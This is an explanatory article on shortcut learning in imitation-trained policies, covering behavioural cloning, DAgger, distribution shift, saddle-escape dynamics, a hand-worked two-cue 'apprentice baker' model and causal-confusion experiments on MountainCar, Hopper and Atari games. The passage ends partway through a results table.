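# Shortcut learning and exploration failure in imitation-trained policies

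## Imitation learning, shortcuts and how gradient descent searches

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. It can fail through shortcut learning, in which the machine reproduces the recordings by relying on something that only happened to accompany the expert's choices. In an experiment from *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf with a horizontal pull, or with a vertical one if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull usually went with a white background. When the experimenters tested the arm against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the upper book fell. The arm succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts.

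### Copying an expert

A policy is a function from what an agent observes to what it does. A robot arm's policy turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands; a language model's policy turns the text so far into the next word. Behavioural cloning is the plainest way to get a policy from an expert. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the recipe: collect demonstrations, choose a model, choose a loss that measures how far the model's actions lie from the expert's, and minimise it. With N recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and an expert action aᵢ, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

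L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

Here π(oᵢ; θ) is the policy's output and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch with the expert's action. If the action is a steering angle, ℓ might be the squared difference between the two angles. When the policy chooses among buttons, ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's button. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no reward function and no risky practice in the real world.

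### Why a low error on recorded data promises little

Policies are usually tested on demonstrations held out of training, so every prediction starts from a situation the expert reached. In use, the policy's own actions determine what it sees next, and a small error can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers. This difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

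Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps. The policy has a chance ε of making its first mistake at each step, and after that it may be wrong for all the remaining steps. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the error rate on held-out data implies an average of 0.1 mistakes per run, but the bound allows 10.

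In the worst case, error grows faster when actions are continuous, such as joint torques. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a policy's error when deployed can exceed its error on expert data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Their proof constructs two systems that the learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations, where the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. The result applies to smooth, simple policies. Policies that predict several future actions at once (an action chunk) can avoid this exponential growth, and so can plain cloning if the expert's data are spread widely enough.

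Ross and colleagues also proposed the standard remedy, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

The policy's performance gap from the expert then grows as uTε rather than T²ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can widen the gap if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. If one slip ruins the run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The guarantee requires an expert to label the states. It also depends on training finding a policy close to the best, because ε now means the error of the best policy on the pooled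 data.

An open-loop test scores a policy's predictions on recordings, while a closed-loop test lets the policy act, so its actions affect what it sees next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives another reason why the two disagree, which is that open-loop scores often penalise a valid alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. The disagreement is an old finding in driving research. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven newer systems and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance from the expert's path and closed-loop driving score, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with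 so few systems. Open-loop scores that count collisions and progress along the route correlated much better with closed-loop score (0.90 across eight systems), so part of the problem is measuring closeness to the expert.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared policies' held-out error with their success on a low-cost arm that picks up a ball and drops it in a basket. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest pose. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The errors are not fully comparable, since Cowling scored this policy over 24 future steps and another over 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs.

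Cowling cut the idle moments before the demonstrator's first movement out of the training data, which raised the motionless arm's successes from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70. This suggests that the policy had learned to stay still from those moments. In the uncut recordings, an arm at rest usually stayed at rest a moment longer, so predicting no movement was usually correct, but an arm that acts on that prediction never starts the task. Cowling compares the failure to that of cars trained by behavior cloning that stop and never start again.

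### Cues, features and shortcuts

A cue is a part of the input that can be used to predict the action, such as the white background or the arm's rest pose. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input, such as whether a book lies on top of another. A network may receive every pixel needed for a feature and still not compute it. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the expert's actions in the training data from a cue that does not determine the right action. The intended policy acts on what the task depends on. Wang and colleagues cite an extreme case from earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop scores on a standard driving dataset.

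A policy can fail a closed-loop test because it relies on a shortcut, but a policy that uses the right features can also fail by drifting off course. A crossed test distinguishes these causes by pairing a cue with a task it never accompanied in training. If training contained only task A with cue A and task B with cue B, the crossed test pairs task A with cue B and task B with cue A. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) uses T for the instructed task, U for the visual information needed to carry it out and Z for the irrelevant cue. The intended policy uses U and T to choose its action, while the shortcut policy uses U and Z.

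Gerigk and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right, as instructed. In training, a purple cup with a blue towel behind it always went left, and a green cup on a bare table always went right. Their policies were vision-language-action models, which are built on a pretrained vision-language model and use images and an instruction to produce robot actions. One of them, SmolVLA-V1, succeeded in every trial with the familiar pairings and in none with the crossed ones, where it always followed the cup and towel instead of the instruction. SmolVLA, a closely related model trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in 47.5% of crossed trials and followed the cue in 27.5%. It failed in some other way in the remaining 25%, which is why Gerigk and colleagues count cue-following separately from failure. They trained each model only once per condition,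 so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

### Exploration without trying anything

The term "exploration" usually belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat the rewarded ones. Exploration fails when the agent never finds an action that leads to reward. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) describes the simplest form of this failure in language models that attempt a problem several times and learn from the differences in score. If every attempt scores zero, the scores don't differ, so the gradient is exactly zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

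A cloned policy tries no actions during training. Whatever it outputs for one recorded frame, the next frame is still the expert's. The only search is among the weights, by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes the signal as local and per-example, with incremental adjustments. Training therefore compares the current policy only with policies that have nearly the same weights, never with a distant one that reads different features. Exploration failure in this sense means that better weights exist but the search does not reach them. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) uses "exploration" in this sense when it says that the Muon optimiser "encourages exploration" of new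 directions by discounting those that other units have already taken.

Gradient descent can miss a useful feature partly because a feature affects the output only through the later weights that use it. If the weights that compute the feature and the weights that use it are both close to zero, changing either set alone barely changes the output, so each gets almost no gradient and the feature stays small. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long a network stays near such a point, called a saddle, where the loss is almost flat although a way down exists. If one layer starts at a small scale ε, the escape time does not depend on ε. With two such layers it grows as log(1/ε), and with r layers, for r of three or more, as 1/ε^(r−2). For ε = 0.01, that is roughly 5, 100 and 10,000 units of time for two, three and four small layers, leaving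 constants aside. A weak correlation between input and target lengthens the escape time further. A feature that has not emerged when the computing budget runs out is missing from the finished model. The theory covers the first escape of a network that starts near zero output, so it does not give the escape time for a network that already relies on a cue.

Once such a network has learned the cue, it also has little error left from which to learn other features. Under cross-entropy with two possible actions, the gradient from one example at the output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy already gives to the right action. At the start p is about 0.5. Once a cue has raised it to 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, fifty times smaller, and the network has to learn any other features from that. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect with points in a plane. When horizontal position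 alone almost separated the two classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. After a slight shift in the points left a narrow horizontal gap between the classes, the network ignored the vertical direction. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. A penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from growing ever more confident on one feature, made it use both directions again.

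The features a network learns early are fairly predictable. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, argue that gradient descent moves from saddle to saddle towards more complex solutions, where a simple solution is one that few hidden units can express. The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. In the two-layer linear networks of *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first, while an idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed. This does not guarantee that Muon avoids shortcuts, and the same paper cites evidence that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features. Reliance on shortcuts also depends on training history. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation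 Benchmarks* (2026), making a texture cue less reliable early in training reduced or delayed reliance on it, but later training on shortcut-heavy data quickly undid the benefit.

### Four relations between shortcut and intended policy

Whether better training can help depends on how well the intended policy and the shortcut each fit the data. For example, an apprentice baker might learn when to take bread out of the oven by copying the master. The intended policy is to look at the crust.

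Escape from a shortcut is slow when the intended policy has the lower training loss and a downhill path leads to it, but the gradient along that path is weak. Suppose an apprentice baker goes by the clock instead of looking at the crust. Nearly every batch takes 25 minutes, but one in fifty browns early. Each early batch pushes the apprentice slightly towards looking at the crust, and enough of them would make the apprentice switch.

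At a **true local minimum**, a better policy exists, but every small change to the weights raises the loss. Similarly, a fast two-finger typist would be faster at touch typing, but switching any single key to its proper finger slows them down.

In a tie, the shortcut and the intended policy fit the training data equally well, so the loss does not favour either. For example, every batch the apprentice saw was brown at exactly 25 minutes, so the apprentice could have learned to go by the colour or by the clock. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term gradient starvation, created a tie by brightening all the dog photographs and darkening all the cat photographs, so that brightness was enough to tell them apart. The network sorted them by brightness alone.

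The shortcut fits the expert's data better than the intended policy does. Suppose an apprentice baker is learning from a master when to open the oven. The master sometimes judges a loaf by a smell the apprentice cannot detect, but always puts on gloves a few seconds before opening the oven. The gloves therefore predict when the master will open it better than the crust does, but they stop being a useful cue when the apprentice works alone.

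Slow escape and local minima are failures of search. Longer training, a different optimiser or a better starting point can fix them, though a flat loss curve does not show whether the network is escaping slowly or stuck in a local minimum. Training for longer is a poor way to find out, because plain gradient descent can take exponentially long to pass a series of saddles, as Rawal and DeWeese note. Ties and favoured shortcuts are failures of information, so minimising the same loss further will not fix them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. In their theory, more data moves a network from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity. In a tie, the complex feature does not improve the fit, however much data of the same kind is added.

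When two cues fit the training data equally well, something other than the loss determines which one the network uses. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 were trained on the same cups and towels but behaved differently because they were built on different pretrained models. Gerigk and colleagues raised SmolVLA-V1's crossed success from 0% to 100% without new demonstrations by adding a training term that makes the visual cues to the task unstable, so that the instruction becomes the more stable cue. This term does add information, because it reflects the designers' knowledge that the image should not determine the task. It can also be hard to tell which cue a network uses. In a well-known test, each image combines a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either half is enough to predict the label. Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks used only the digit, but *From the Loss Landscape to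 Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the top-ranked components of what the networks learned and finds that they do attend to the photograph.

Four questions place any particular failure:

1. What is the cue?
2. What feature is missing?
3. Would the intended policy have fitted the training data better than the shortcut?
4. What made the policy change?

In the bookshelf task, the arm's policy relied on the white background and ignored whether a book lay on top. The background usually, but not always, accompanied the horizontal pull, so the intended policy should have fitted the demonstrations better, unless the network memorised the exceptions. This suggests that gradient descent failed to find the intended policy. When the experimenters filtered out demonstrations that tied the horizontal pull to the white background, success rose to 21 of 25. Because they changed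 the data and not the search, the result cannot show whether training was stuck in a true local minimum or was only slow to escape.

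## A policy with two cues, worked by hand

An invented policy with three weights is enough to produce both a slow escape and a tie, and a fourth weight adds a true local minimum. In the apprentice baker example, the expert's action y is +1 (take the bread out) or −1 (leave it in), each half the time. The intended cue x, the colour of the crust, always equals y. The easy cue s, the clock, is also +1 or −1, but its correlation with y is c, so it is wrong in a fraction (1 − c)/2 of the examples, or one in 200 at c = 0.99.

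The policy's output is

w·s + u·v·x

The policy can read the clock directly, so the clock needs only one weight, w. The crust needs two, u and v, because the policy has to compute the colour before it can act on it. Here u stands for the weights that compute the colour, and v for the weights that use it. At the start, w is 0, and u and v are both 0.001.

The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. Since x always equals y, the average works out as

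L = ½[(1 − uv)² − 2cw(1 − uv) + w²]

Gradient flow is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, where time is the number of steps multiplied by their size. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps. Each weight moves at a speed equal to minus the slope of the loss in its direction:

dw/dt = c(1 − uv) − w

du/dt = v(1 − uv − cw)

dv/dt = u(1 − uv − cw)

### The plateau

At the start uv is one millionth, so the first equation is very nearly dw/dt = c − w. The clock's weight rises towards c and covers 95% of the distance in three units of time. Meanwhile u and v, which stay equal, grow at rate 1 − cw, which starts at 1 and falls to 1 − c² as w approaches c.

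Both u and v have to grow about a thousandfold before they matter. At a constant growth rate of 1 − c², this takes ln(1000)/(1 − c²) ≈ 6.9/(1 − c²) units of time.

| Correlation c | Examples where s is wrong | Loss on the plateau | Growth rate of u and v | Escape time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no s at all | – | – | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 20 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 200 | 0.010 | 0.0199 | 347 |
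| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | never |

These are estimates. Integrating the full equations until uv overtakes w gives about 35 and 332 for the two middle rows, so the shortcut formula is good enough.

During the plateau at c = 0.99, the policy picks the right action in 99.5% of held-out examples. In a crossed test, where the clock always contradicts the crust, it gets every example wrong, because its output toward the right action is uv − w, or about −0.99. It starts getting these examples right when uv exceeds w, which happens when both are close to ½. After that, w falls back to zero because the crust fully predicts the right action.

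The rate 1 − c² has two equal parts, one from examples where the clock is right and one from examples where it is wrong. The first group is common but has a small remaining error, 1 − c, while the second is rare but has a large error, 1 + c. Multiplying each group's error by its share of the data gives (1 − c²)/2 in both cases. At c = 0.99, the clock is wrong in one example in 200, and those examples provide half of the push towards the crust.

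Is the plateau a saddle or a minimum? Suppose w has already adjusted to its best value for the current u and v, which is c(1 − uv). The loss is then

L = ½(1 − c²)(1 − uv)²

At u = v = 0 the slope of the loss is zero. Raising u and v together lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it, so the shortcut is a saddle for any c below 1. The steepness of the way down is proportional to 1 − c², which makes escape slow when c is close to 1.

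At c = 1 the factor in front is zero. Every combination with w + uv = 1 then has zero loss, whether it uses only the clock, only the crust or some of each. Gradient flow stops at the first such combination it reaches. While w is rising, u and v grow by a factor of about 2.7, to 0.0027, and then stay there.

### Why the clock comes first

The crust is the better predictor at every c below 1, so it may seem odd that the clock wins at all. The reason is the second weight. Suppose the crust needed only one weight, a, starting at zero like w. The equations are then linear, and their solution gives

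a − w = 1 − e^(−(1−c)t)

This is positive from the first instant. The weight on the crust stays larger than the weight on the clock throughout training, so the policy never fails a crossed test. The last of w still takes a long time to disappear when c is near 1.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found the same divide between linear and nonlinear networks. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In the synthetic data, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut less often, but the experimenters could amplify the shortcut, for instance by multiplying its values by 64. Linear networks stayed close to the statistically best mix of the two features. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer leaned towards the amplified shortcut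 even when it was the worse predictor, and deeper networks leaned further.

Their theorem gives the exchange rate between the two properties. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplifications of two features and μ₁ and μ₂ their average signals, which grow with predictivity. A linear network has no bias towards availability. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the difference in sensitivity to the two features has the sign of

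a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

so amplification and signal count equally. Put in predictivities of 85% and 90%, and the formula lets the worse feature win once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the better one. That figure should not be taken literally for a real network. The proof covers two-layer networks of nearly infinite width, assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, and replaces the ReLU network's exact formula with a quadratic approximation.

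The effect also appears in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell types of bird apart in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. It relied on the background more than an ideal statistician would. Shrinking the background's area or removing its colour raised accuracy on the pictures where bird and background did not match. Scale affects the two-cue policy in the same way. If x is ten times larger, u and v grow ten times faster and escape at c = 0.99 takes 35 units. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar dependence on scale for a linear robot policy.

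Another way to make a feature hard is to bend the boundary it requires. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. Their theorem covers data in which two inputs each predict the label perfectly and the rest are noise. A single threshold on the simpler input separates the classes, while the harder input needs two because one class lies between two groups of the other. They proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units soon classifies almost perfectly, while its weights on the harder input barely move from their starting values. With d inputs, the weights on the simpler one end up larger by a factor of roughly √d. The proof needs small random starting weights, fixed output weights, enough data and the hinge loss, which is zero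 for an example once the network has classified it by a wide enough margin.

If the inputs were equally accurate, the data wouldn't show which was better to use. But Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the simple input was right at most 95% of the time, while each of the harder ones, with seven alternating bands, was right 100% of the time. Networks of six sizes still relied only on the simple input and scored about 95% on new data. When that input was removed, networks of the same sizes learned the harder ones and scored 100%. So the networks could represent and learn a better solution than the one they used.

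In the two-cue policy, a clock that is wrong in 5% of examples (c = 0.9) delays learning of the crust by only 36 units. These networks never switched, presumably because they had memorised most of the exceptions, since their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, higher than the simple input allows. The two-cue policy cannot memorise anything, so its exceptions keep pushing it towards the crust for as long as it gets them wrong. A large network can memorise exceptions one by one, which removes that push. Averaging several independently trained networks did not bring in the harder inputs, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed examples.

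### Plateaus in larger networks

Zhang and colleagues proved that if a narrow network reaches a point where its gradient is zero, a wider network of the same design also has a zero-gradient point at which it computes the same function. The extra units either copy existing ones or do nothing. The saddle where the two-cue policy plateaus is an example, since w = c is the best that a policy without the crust path can do, and the gradient there is still zero when the path is present but inactive. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. It doesn't guarantee that the wider network's zero-gradient point is a saddle, although earlier work shows that it usually is under mild conditions.

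A silent unit provably stays silent if its weights are exactly zero. If u and v had started at 0 instead of 0.001, the policy would never have learned the crust at any c. Small random weights can grow, but they do so at different speeds. In a two-layer linear network, the weights along each direction of the data grow exponentially at a rate set by how strongly that direction correlates with the target. Suppose the weights start near 0.001 and the second direction's correlation is half as strong as the first's. By the time the first weight reaches about 1, the second has reached only about 0.03, so the network behaves as if it had one unit. Zhang and colleagues derive this for gradient flow from small starting weights. Their account of how training then moves from one saddle to the next rests on heuristic arguments, worked out in detail for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic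 in their weights.

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how deeper networks first escape the saddle where all weights are zero. Along the fastest escape path, the later layers carry mostly one direction of information. In layer ℓ, the strongest direction is at least ℓ^¼ times as strong as any other, or at least twice as strong in layer 16. Like Rawal and DeWeese's escape times, this result covers only the first feature a network learns, and a shortcut's plateau comes later.

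Networks with two input streams, such as images and sound, have the same kind of plateau. When a deep linear network trains on both streams together, it can go through a phase of using only one, and this phase lasts longer the deeper the layer where the streams merge. If the network has more weights than the data can determine, a long phase can leave it permanently reliant on one stream. The two-cue policy merges its streams as late as possible, because w shares no weights with u and v. Learning the clock therefore trains nothing that the policy could later use to learn the crust.

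### A true local minimum

Now suppose the crust cue is multiplied by three weights, so that the output is w·s + u₁u₂u₃·x, and set c = 0.9. If all three start at the same value u, each grows at a speed of (1 − c²)u² once w has settled. The third small weight slows escape sharply, as a third small layer does in Rawal and DeWeese's theory. Starting from 0.001, escape takes about 1/(0.19 × 0.001), or 5,300 units, compared with 36 for two weights. Training for long enough would still complete the escape.

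Weight decay changes that. It is a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights and so pulls every weight towards zero. Apply it at strength 0.01 to the three crust weights only, which adds ½ × 0.01 × (u₁² + u₂² + u₃²) to the loss. While the weights are small, their common speed becomes

du/dt = u(0.19u − 0.01)

The bracket is negative when u is below 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05. Weights that start below this value shrink back to zero, and weights that start above it grow.

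A much better policy exists the whole time. At u = 0.98 the loss is about 0.015, nearly all of it the penalty, while the shortcut's loss is 0.095. But near the shortcut, using the crust brings a benefit proportional to u³ and adds a decay penalty proportional to u². For small enough u the added penalty is larger than the benefit, whichever way the weights move, so the shortcut is a local minimum.

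The barrier around it is tiny. Along the path where the three weights grow together, the loss has to rise by only 0.000014 before it can fall by 0.08. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so it cannot cross even this barrier, however long training runs. The random noise of ordinary small-batch training might cross it, but would have to raise all three weights to about 0.05 together. Features that don't reduce the loss until every part is in place, such as parity (whether a count is odd or even), are a harder case of the same problem.

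Weight decay cannot create this trap when there are only two crust weights. The benefit and the penalty are then both proportional to u² for small u, and whichever is larger at the start stays larger until the policy is close to its best. If 1 − c² is above 0.01, the weights still grow, but more slowly. If it is below 0.01, which happens when c exceeds about 0.995, the shortcut does have the lowest penalised loss, because the extra weights add more to the penalty than the better fit takes off the loss. Marty and colleagues describe this tradeoff in terms of data compression. They compared trained networks with ideal compressors on a partly synthetic benchmark and found that both moved through the same sequence of features as the amount of data grew.

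### Three remedies

In the earlier case of two crust weights without decay, escape takes 347 units at c = 0.99. Three changes to training shorten it, each in a different way.

| Change to training | Escape at c = 0.99 | Escape at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 347 | never |
| Hide s in half the examples | 14 | 14 |
| Slow the learning of w twentyfold | 8 | 8, but w stays at 0.34 |
| Weight the examples where s is wrong ten times | 38 | never |

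Hiding the clock means setting s to 0 in a random half of the examples. In those examples w contributes nothing, so only u and v can reduce the error, and they grow at rate 1. In the other half they grow at rate 1 − c² as before. The average rate is 1 − c²/2, or 0.51, so growing by a factor of 1000 takes ln(1000)/0.51, or about 14. At c = 1 the average rate is 0.5, so hiding the clock also resolves a tie. A policy that reads only the clock now fails on half its training examples, so it can no longer fit the data as well as one that reads the crust. Hiding the clock also makes the local minimum easier to escape, lowering the starting value needed in the three-weight model at c = 0.9 from 0.05 to about 0.017.

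Slowing w works because the policy no longer reaches the plateau before it learns the crust, although the growth rate on the plateau is as low as ever. With a learning rate one twentieth of the others', w reaches only about 0.3 after eight units. Until then u and v grow at close to full speed, and they overtake it. Dividing s by 4.5 would have the same effect, because the speed at which w's contribution grows depends on the square of the cue's size. Dividing s corresponds to shrinking the background in the bird photographs.

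The weakness of this remedy is that w is still about a third when the crust takes over. At c = 0.99, w then needs on the order of 1,000 units to decay. At c = 1 it never does, and the policy settles at w = 0.34 and uv = 0.66, which is enough to choose the right action in a crossed test, but with a third of the normal margin. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the theory of networks with two input streams, that rebalancing the gradients cannot by itself fully correct the bias that a single-stream phase leaves.

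Weighting the examples where the clock is wrong ten times more heavily raises their effective share of the data from 0.5% to 4.8% and lowers the correlation between s and y from 0.99 to about 0.90, which reduces the escape time to 38. A weight of 100 would reduce it to about 8. At c = 1 there are no such examples, so reweighting does not help with a tie. In a large network, it may also help less than the formula predicts if the network can memorise the few examples that receive the extra weight.

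All three remedies require someone to know that the clock is the cue to suppress. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, doesn't require this knowledge, so it is worth checking whether it would work here.

The paper proves that when two features differ in strength, making the stronger one stronger still reduces the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. A feature's strength combines how often it appears and how large it is. The proof assumes cross-entropy loss with two classes, ordinary weight decay, a small overlap between the features, and a network so wide that training changes the weighting of its features but hardly changes the features themselves. In the training equations, each example has a variable that tracks how much it still contributes to the gradient, and ordinary weight decay couples these variables through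 the features that the examples share. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared output removes the coupling, so each variable evolves independently and a strong feature no longer reduces the response to a weak one.

The same penalty does not help in the two-cue policy. Under squared error, adding a multiple of the squared output is equivalent to lowering the target slightly, say from 1 to 0.9. The clock's weight settles lower by the same proportion, so u and v still grow at exactly 1 − c². Squared error already discourages overconfident outputs, so the penalty has no excess confidence to remove.

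Changing to cross-entropy, the loss that the theorem assumes, does not fix this. The growth rate of u and v then starts at ½ and falls to ½(1 − c²) on the plateau, which is the same relative slowdown as before. The only difference is in a tie (c = 1), where the weights keep growing slowly because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, and the crust eventually overtakes the clock after about half a million units. An output penalty prevents this. In a tie, u grows by a factor of e each time w rises by 1, whatever the loss, so a penalty that holds the output at 2 leaves u at 0.007 and the crust's contribution at 0.00005.

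The theorem and the two-cue policy give different results because the difficulty lies in different parts of learning. In a very wide network, the weaker feature is present from the start, but the stronger one may eliminate the error before the network gives the weaker one enough weight. In the two-cue policy, the crust feature must be built from almost nothing. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, which worked out its equations for the extreme case of one data point per class, warned that training would miss features that are "very informative but rare". The crust appears in every example, but its advantage over the clock is rare in this sense. At c = 0.99, that advantage shows in one batch of bread in 200, and capping the policy's confidence does not make those batches more common.

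## Policies that read a displayed copy of the previous action

In causal confusion, a cloned policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's actions as their cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) introduce the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. They imagine two policies trained on the same drives, one that sees the windscreen and the dashboard and one that sees only the windscreen. Both predict the driver's actions well on recordings, but only the policy that doesn't see the dashboard drives well. The policy that sees it has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only when that policy brakes.

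Suppose the camera records 30 frames a second and the driver brakes for two seconds in every minute. A policy that brakes exactly when the brake light is on disagrees with the driver on two of the 1,800 frames in each minute, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. On the road, the same policy never brakes, because the light is off when the car sets out and comes on only when the policy brakes. The policy ignores the pedestrian in front of the car. Learning to respond to the pedestrian would improve its predictions on only two frames a minute, so those frames influence training as weakly as the rare early loaves in the baker's example.

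### Five tasks with the cue added by hand

De Haan and colleagues created this situation in five standard tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The other three are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and cloned it with and without the previous action in the input. The two clones had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations.

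In MountainCar and Hopper, the observation is a short list of numbers, and the experimenters added the previous action as one more entry. For the comparison policy, they filled that entry with random noise. In the games, a policy sees two consecutive frames, and they drew a small white digit on the screen to show the previous action.

They also varied the amount of data, from 100 to 5,000 recorded steps in MountainCar, 100 to 300,000 in Hopper and 10,000 to 800,000 in Pong. Without the cue, the clones' reward rose towards the expert's as the data grew, but clones with the cue needed many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did. Error on held-out demonstrations was close to zero for all the clones, so it could not be used to predict which ones would perform poorly.

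A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, in a game to 21. The clone without the digit scored 15.0, a comfortable win. The clone with the digit scored −4.0, even though its loss on held-out demonstrations was lower. The shortcut therefore improved the fit to the demonstrations, and better optimisation alone would not have removed it.

That conclusion holds for the policies that training produced. If the expert's moves depended only on the two frames, a flawless policy could predict them without the digit, and no cue could predict them better. The networks in the experiment learned from a limited number of games and were not flawless, so the digit still helped them predict the expert's moves.

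### Searching over subsets of the input

De Haan and colleagues tried to find the cue by analysing recordings from MountainCar. The previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the next one, between the values for the two inputs that the expert really used (0.377 and 0.707 bits). A standard test for causes measures how much an input helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs carried less than 0.03 bits by that measure, and the cue carried the most. The test fails because MountainCar's physics is deterministic. The previous state and action already determine the car's present position and speed, so these inputs add almost no information even though they are the true causes.

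Their remedy therefore needs something beyond the recordings. In its main version, that is the total reward of each episode:

1. Split the observation into separate numbers, each describing one thing. MountainCar and Hopper supply such numbers already. For the games, an encoder, which is a network that learns to compress each image and rebuild it, produces 30 numbers (50 for UpNDown in the final version of the paper).
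2. Train one network on random subsets of these inputs. For every example, switch each input on or off by a coin toss, and give the network the remaining inputs together with a list of which ones are on. With 30 inputs, the trained network contains about a billion policies, one for each subset.
3. Choose a subset, let its policy play one episode, and record the total reward.
4. Fit a linear regression of reward on the subsets tried so far, which estimates how much each input helps or hurts. Use it to choose more promising subsets, and go back to step 3.
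5. When the episodes run out, keep the inputs that the regression rates as helpful and switch off the rest permanently.

With 30 inputs, the regression estimates only 31 numbers, one per input and a constant, instead of testing a billion subsets, but it assumes that the inputs' effects on reward add up.

A second version uses an expert's answers instead of rewards. It runs the subset policies to collect states, picks the states where the policies disagree most, and queries the expert for the right action in each. It then rates each subset by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers.

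Step 2 extends the earlier remedy of hiding the clock in half the examples to every input at once. When the digit is off, the network has to use the ball. It can still use the digit when the digit is on, because the list of active inputs lets it behave differently in the two cases. The two-cue policy had no such list and had to use the same weights in both cases. Here, only the search in steps 3 to 5 can switch the digit off permanently.

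### Results against dropout, DAgger and GAIL

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward selected the correct inputs and came close to the policy without the cue after tens of episodes. For the games, the preprint of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* gives scores after 1,000 episodes of search:

| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No digit | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Digit | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
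| No digit, with encoder | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Digit, with encoder | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Digit, with encoder and subset search | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Digit, dropout | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

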